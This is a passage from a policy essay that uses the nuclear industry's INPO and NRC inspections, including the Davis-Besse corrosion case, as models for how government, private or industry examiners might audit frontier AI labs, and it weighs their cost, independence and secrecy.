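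INPO's teams visit each plant about every two years, alternating between a full review and a smaller visit. In a full review, 18 to 25 people look at nine areas of work, including operations, maintenance, chemistry and fire protection, and at how well these fit together. They watch operators deal with simulated emergencies and, where they can, attend a start-up or a planned drill. The smaller visit has a core team of four, and INPO adds people if it is worried about the plant's performance. Between visits, an INPO employee follows the data from about six plants and sends the plants' managers a summary twice a quarter.

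Many of the examiners come from other plants. About 70 of INPO's 375 staff are on loan from member companies, typically for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected the industry to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. These visitors know the work from their own plants and take ideas back with them. INPO's annual budget is about $110 million, or roughly $5 million per member, and members' dues cover most of it.

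Each team gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and presents its results to the utility's chief executive. The score and the report stay private, but the other chief executives hear about them. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chief executives met several times a year and had to attend a meeting on the evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but was less clear about two of its coal-fired ones.

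If a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive approaches the utility's chief executive, then its board, and can finally suspend its membership. INPO has no legal authority over utilities, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), but membership affects whether a company can insure its reactors. INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the utilities, and says that the results affect members' premiums. According to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020), this insurer underwrites essentially all the property insurance for US nuclear utilities. Devanney, a commentator who thinks INPO far more effective than the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

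The utilities also have a financial reason to care how safely other companies run their reactors. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator has to help pay for a major accident at anyone's plant, as Reddy explains in an essay on insuring AI.

INPO also has a regulator behind it. If INPO learns that a utility has broken a federal rule, it tells the utility to report the breach and makes sure the NRC is told if the utility doesn't. In 2010 Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, wanted a similar body for offshore drilling, "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). The commission recommended such a body, but according to Petroleum News it also warned that self-regulation by businesses had a "highly checkered history" and that an industry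 as fragmented as oil would have to adapt the model.

### Has INPO made plants safer?

US nuclear plants run better than they did in 1979. INPO reports that by the end of 2024, the median plant could produce more than 93% of its maximum output. Emergency shutdowns (scrams) stayed at record lows for two years, then increased in late 2023 and early 2024.

Utilities also profit from this. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), INPO executive Jeff Place says that recovering from even a simple scram costs roughly $10 million. Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

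INPO's contribution is difficult to separate from everything else that changed. The NRC also responded to Three Mile Island by inspecting plants more closely, which led to shutdowns lasting several years at plants it thought unsafe, as the economists David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell point out. Even *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's own trade association, NEI, credits the improvement since 2000 to the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a change in the rules.

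INPO's campaigns against particular faults are slightly better evidence. Scrams caused by generator problems rose from about two a year to about five, so in 2004 INPO began sending specialist teams to look at generators. It stopped when performance improved, and resumed its monitoring in 2016 when problems increased again. This suggests the attention helped, although a run of failures can also end by chance.

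Most of these figures measure reliability, which overlaps only partly with safety. A plant can produce electricity almost without interruption while a serious fault develops.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC stations its own inspectors at each nuclear plant all year, whereas an INPO team leaves after its visit. The NRC inspectors check compliance with federal rules, which set a minimum, while INPO compares plants with the best in the industry. The NRC can fine a company and suspend or revoke its licence.

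INPO's evaluations are nevertheless more thorough than the NRC's inspections, even in the regulator's opinion. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". In the early 1980s, NRC staff who accompanied INPO's teams judged INPO's evaluations more comprehensive than the NRC's own special inspections of plant management. The NRC carried out ten of those inspections in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work.

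In 1990 the NRC told its resident inspectors to read every INPO report on their plant and check that it roughly agreed with the NRC's own findings. The inspectors could not keep a copy or use the report as a basis for regulatory action. This kept the reports confidential while ensuring that someone in government knew what INPO's evaluators had found. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement if it had its own inspectors.

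INPO and the NRC depend on each other, which could become a weakness. INPO's private warnings matter more because the NRC could act. Nieh has justified plans to reduce NRC inspections by arguing that the industry's safety culture is very strong. If INPO's influence partly depends on the NRC, the NRC may weaken INPO by relying on it and inspecting less.

Newer companies are also less keen to join. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, which has Sam Altman's support, hoped to join. An adviser to a third, Aalo, said it was too early to commit. Most of these companies have not yet produced electricity, so they may join later. But they resemble AI labs more closely than the old utilities do, and their hesitation suggests that labs could be hard to recruit to a voluntary body.

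### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the lid, and the acid had eaten into the steel. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the hole was about six inches deep and reached the vessel's stainless steel liner. Only this thin liner held in the reactor's high-pressure water at that spot.

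The liner held, and nobody was hurt. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, agreed to keep the reactor shut until it had replaced the lid and improved the plant's safety culture. The NRC fined the company more than $5 million, according to the agency's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

Evidence of the corrosion had existed since at least 1998. INPO was evaluating plants at least every two years or so, so its teams had probably visited at least twice before anyone found the hole. INPO's reports on the plant are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators saw signs of the leak, missed them, or reported them to managers who did nothing.

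The NRC's inspectors had better opportunities and also failed. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, someone showed the resident inspector a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid (reproduced in GAO 2004). The working notes in NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that NRC staff also knew the plant kept having to clean its air coolers and radiation monitors. They had discussed the cleaning at morning meetings, but the regional office hadn't thought it important. An inspector who sees the same nuisance every week may stop asking what causes it.

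The NRC's task force concluded that the damage was preventable. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the task force blamed the NRC, the owner and the industry for failing to follow up on what other plants had learned about such leaks. In 2003 INPO began sending specialist teams to look for this kind of corrosion. Davis-Besse therefore counts against both INPO and resident inspectors, and particularly against the assumption that, with two sets of examiners, each will catch what the other misses.

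An earlier failure at the same plant is more relevant to examinations of conduct. In the summer of 1984, the NRC sent a special team to inspect how Davis-Besse's managers ran operations, maintenance and training. Not long afterwards, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system that supplied the plant's feedwater. The inspection had not revealed how vulnerable the equipment was. The NRC replaced these inspections with ones that began with the equipment and turned to the managers if inspectors found a fault. An examiner of AI labs should likewise choose some of the records to read by starting from faults in the model.

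### What other industries needed

AI companies have no shared insurer and no NRC, so it helps to know which parts of such a system are essential. Mitch and colleagues at RAND compared seven American schemes that make companies follow security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They identified four elements that the schemes needed:

- an organisation with enough authority, money and expertise to run the scheme
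- clear security requirements
- a way to verify that companies meet them, such as audits
- penalties, or benefits that the organisation can withdraw.

Where one of the four was weak, fewer companies complied and gaps in security were more common. INPO has the first three and relies on the insurer and the NRC for much of the fourth.

Mitch and colleagues then rated four possible arrangements for AI.

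| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval needed to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certificates from an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they concern security more than how a lab conducts training runs or decides on releases. The low rating for an industry body also rests on the assumption that a company risks little more than its reputation by staying out. INPO's members risk losing their insurance, which may explain why INPO seems to do better than the rating suggests.

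### Three possible examiners

A government body, private auditors or an industry body could carry out an examination like the one outlined earlier. The ratings below are rough, and a well-written law could change several of them.

| | Government body | Private auditors | Industry body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Uneven | High, but few people have it | Highest, if labs lend good staff |
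| Independence | High from labs, lower from politicians | Depends on who pays | Low |
| Access to secrets | As wide as the law allows | As wide as the contract allows | Wide, except where rivals are involved |
| Power to compel correction | Strong, with a law behind it | An unfavourable report | Expulsion |
| Yearly cost per lab | A few million dollars | $1 million or more for a moderate audit | About $5 million, judging by INPO |

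The shortage of skilled people is less severe than it seems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) put the number of frontier labs at roughly five. If eight examiners spent ten days a year at each, the visits would take 400 person-days. If preparation and writing up took another 800, the total would be 1,200 person-days a year, or the work of about six full-time people. They would have to be very good, and some would have to understand large training runs without working for a lab. But a government could afford to pay six people, or even 20, what the labs pay.

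The Institute for Security and Technology argued that, because there are few labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors instead, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Their argument is stronger for testing models, where methods change every few months, than for checking who approved a copy of the weights.

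A government body would have conflicts of its own. At the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Public Meeting* (2003), a member of the board's staff described the Department of Energy as the customer, owner and enforcer of rules at its nuclear sites, roles whose demands sometimes competed. A government that buys a lab's models and wants the country to stay ahead of China would be in a similar position. An examiner who answered directly to a minister might also be pressured to go easy on a favoured company or hard on a disliked one. A fixed term of office, like the eight years that the director of Naval Reactors serves, would help the examiner resist that pressure.

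The three candidates differ most in what they can do when a lab refuses to correct a fault. A private auditor can report the refusal or resign. An industry body can expel the lab. Such a body already exists, the Frontier Model Forum, and Lawfare reports that every major frontier lab except xAI belongs to it. But xAI has trained and released its models without being a member, so expulsion would not be much of a threat. A government body with the legal authority could fine the lab or forbid a training run until the lab fixed the fault.

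For these reasons, a government body seems like the best choice to conduct the main examination. Hiring or borrowing skilled people for a body with legal power is easier than giving that power to a group that already has the skills. But the body needs enough power to make labs act on its findings. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, a federal agency would evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and if the agency missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Under such a rule, an understaffed agency would miss deadlines and soon have no influence over releases.

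An industry body could still do better than the others at making every lab learn from an incident at one of them. INPO's members have to report events at their plants, within six working days for the most urgent. INPO analyses the reports and issues recommendations, and its teams later check at each plant whether the most important recommendations were effective. After OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, Anthropic chose to search its own records and found three incidents. Under a system like INPO's, every lab would have had to act on such a warning, and examiners would have checked that it had. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) looked at aviation as well as nuclear power and concluded that voluntary initiatives could play an important part in AI safety, partly by drawing on the companies' own expertise.

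Lawfare proposes a mix of self-regulation and government oversight, modelled on the body that regulates American stockbrokers. Labs would have to join a body through which they write binding rules for themselves, and a government agency would have to approve the rules and could change them. This would make good use of the labs' knowledge, but the rules would probably start out weak, and the agency would need its own experts to know where to strengthen them.

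### Who pays, and who examines a rival

An auditor chosen and paid by a lab has a reason to keep that lab happy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that a lab can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

Under a simple levy, each lab would pay into a fund according to its size, and the examining body would choose the team. INPO's dues work much like this, since a member that dislikes its score can't hire a different examiner. A payment of $5 million a year, about what INPO's average member pays, would be 1% of revenue for a company that just met the $500 million threshold in the Illinois law, and a far smaller share for the leading labs.

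Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, co-founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that aims to make outside audits effective and universal. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists its funders, who include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though no executives. No donor provides more than half the money. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and two other companies have also offered AVERI free use of their models. None of this is improper, and Brundage disclosed it without obvious pressure to do so. But an examining body with powers over the labs should probably refuse such gifts and pay for its own access.

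INPO's use of visiting experts would be the hardest part to copy. In 1979 most utilities had a local monopoly, so an engineer from one company could read another's maintenance records without gaining any commercial advantage. INPO still forbids its members to use its information for that purpose. An OpenAI engineer who examined a training run at Anthropic could learn things worth a great deal of money, and would still know them after returning to OpenAI.

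Rivals might also be poor judges. An examiner who owns shares in one lab could profit from a harsh report on another. Lenient reports are perhaps more likely in a group of five labs, because the company a lab criticises this year will examine that lab next year.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for anyone who moves between a lab and an auditor, in either direction. Its length is hard to set, because an engineer who left a lab two years ago may no longer know how labs train models, while one who left two months ago may still have close friends and unvested shares there. Six months to a year, with a rule that examiners sell any shares in AI labs, seems a tolerable compromise. Current employees of rival labs could still help with less sensitive subjects, such as how quickly staff respond to a drill. For access lists and storage, examiners could come from banks or cloud computing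 companies that don't train frontier models.

### What should the public see?

INPO told GAO that it kept its reports secret because utility staff speak more openly to an evaluator when they won't be quoted in a newspaper. It also said that a company that expects publicity becomes defensive and aims to meet the legal minimum instead of trying to excel. In 1990 a federal court accepted a version of this argument when it ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO's reports on safety events from a campaign group.

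The secrecy also kept some safety warnings from the public. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC did not issue a public warning about a possible safety problem because INPO had already told the industry in private. The NRC issued about 90 such warnings a year, so the public missed roughly one in 16. One of the missed warnings concerned faulty settings on a type of relief valve at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its warnings regardless of what INPO had told its members.

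Whether publication makes an industry safer depends on how much candour it costs and how much pressure it adds. Suppose that in a secret examination staff admit to 60 faults and the examiners find another 40, and the lab fixes 60% of the total, or 60 faults. Suppose that publication halves the admissions to 30 but shames the lab into fixing 90% of what comes to light. The lab then fixes 63 of 70 faults, so the result is slightly better even though the examiners learned less. (The numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would favour secrecy.)

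The public can tolerate INPO's secrecy partly because the NRC publishes a good deal, including utilities' own reports of events at their plants. AI labs have no comparable public record. If their examiners copied INPO's confidentiality without a regulator like the NRC in place, outsiders would have to trust both the labs and the examiners.

A sensible rule would have examiners publish what they looked at and for how long; the grades for weights, training runs and releases; the number of serious findings; and anything the lab refused to show them. They would withhold the interviews and any detail that could help a thief. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose giving outsiders a summary or redacted version of the report, and giving the full report to the company's board and executives and sometimes to a regulator.

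After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. This gives firms a reason to fix the problems in time. For an AI lab, 12 months would be too long, since the lab might have replaced its models several times, but 60 or 90 days could work. Brundage wants a similar board to oversee AI auditors, with the power to fine them or withdraw their accreditation.

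### What the labs say

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of the leading labs, including Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had agreed by July that outsiders should scrutinise frontier models before public release. The Trump administration publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" (the FDA is the US agency that approves medicines) because it feared that regulation would slow American companies in the race with China. In private, officials admitted that a completely hands-off policy was untenable, and they had already intervened over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer.

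The labs' remaining objections are mostly about the terms of an examination. One is that it could expose trade secrets, which were Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment this autumn. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict agreements. That is a good answer for access logs and incident records, but a weaker one for training methods, because a rival could learn what a lab was trying from even a short description of why a training run went wrong.

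A lab can also fairly object to accepting burdens that its competitors avoid. If it pauses a training run because of a finding while a competitor refuses to admit examiners, it falls behind. Anthropic made a similar argument when it revised its safety policy. Reformers who want compulsory membership or a legal duty have the better reply, since the same rule would then apply to every American lab. It would not cover labs in other countries, and an American examiner could do little about that.

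Delay is a stronger objection to approval before each release than to an annual examination. Brundage himself thinks that requiring government approval before a company deploys a model will "rarely if ever be the right approach for AI". An annual examination need not delay anything unless the examiners find a critical fault, and a lab in a hurry to release a model would then have a good reason to fix it quickly.

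The pre-release testing that the chief executives have agreed to would not cover the security of the weights, how training runs are conducted or how the labs use models internally. Amodei and Altman have gone further by promising outside evaluators employee-level access, but these promises are voluntary. No American law currently requires either company to keep the evaluators or to correct the problems they find.
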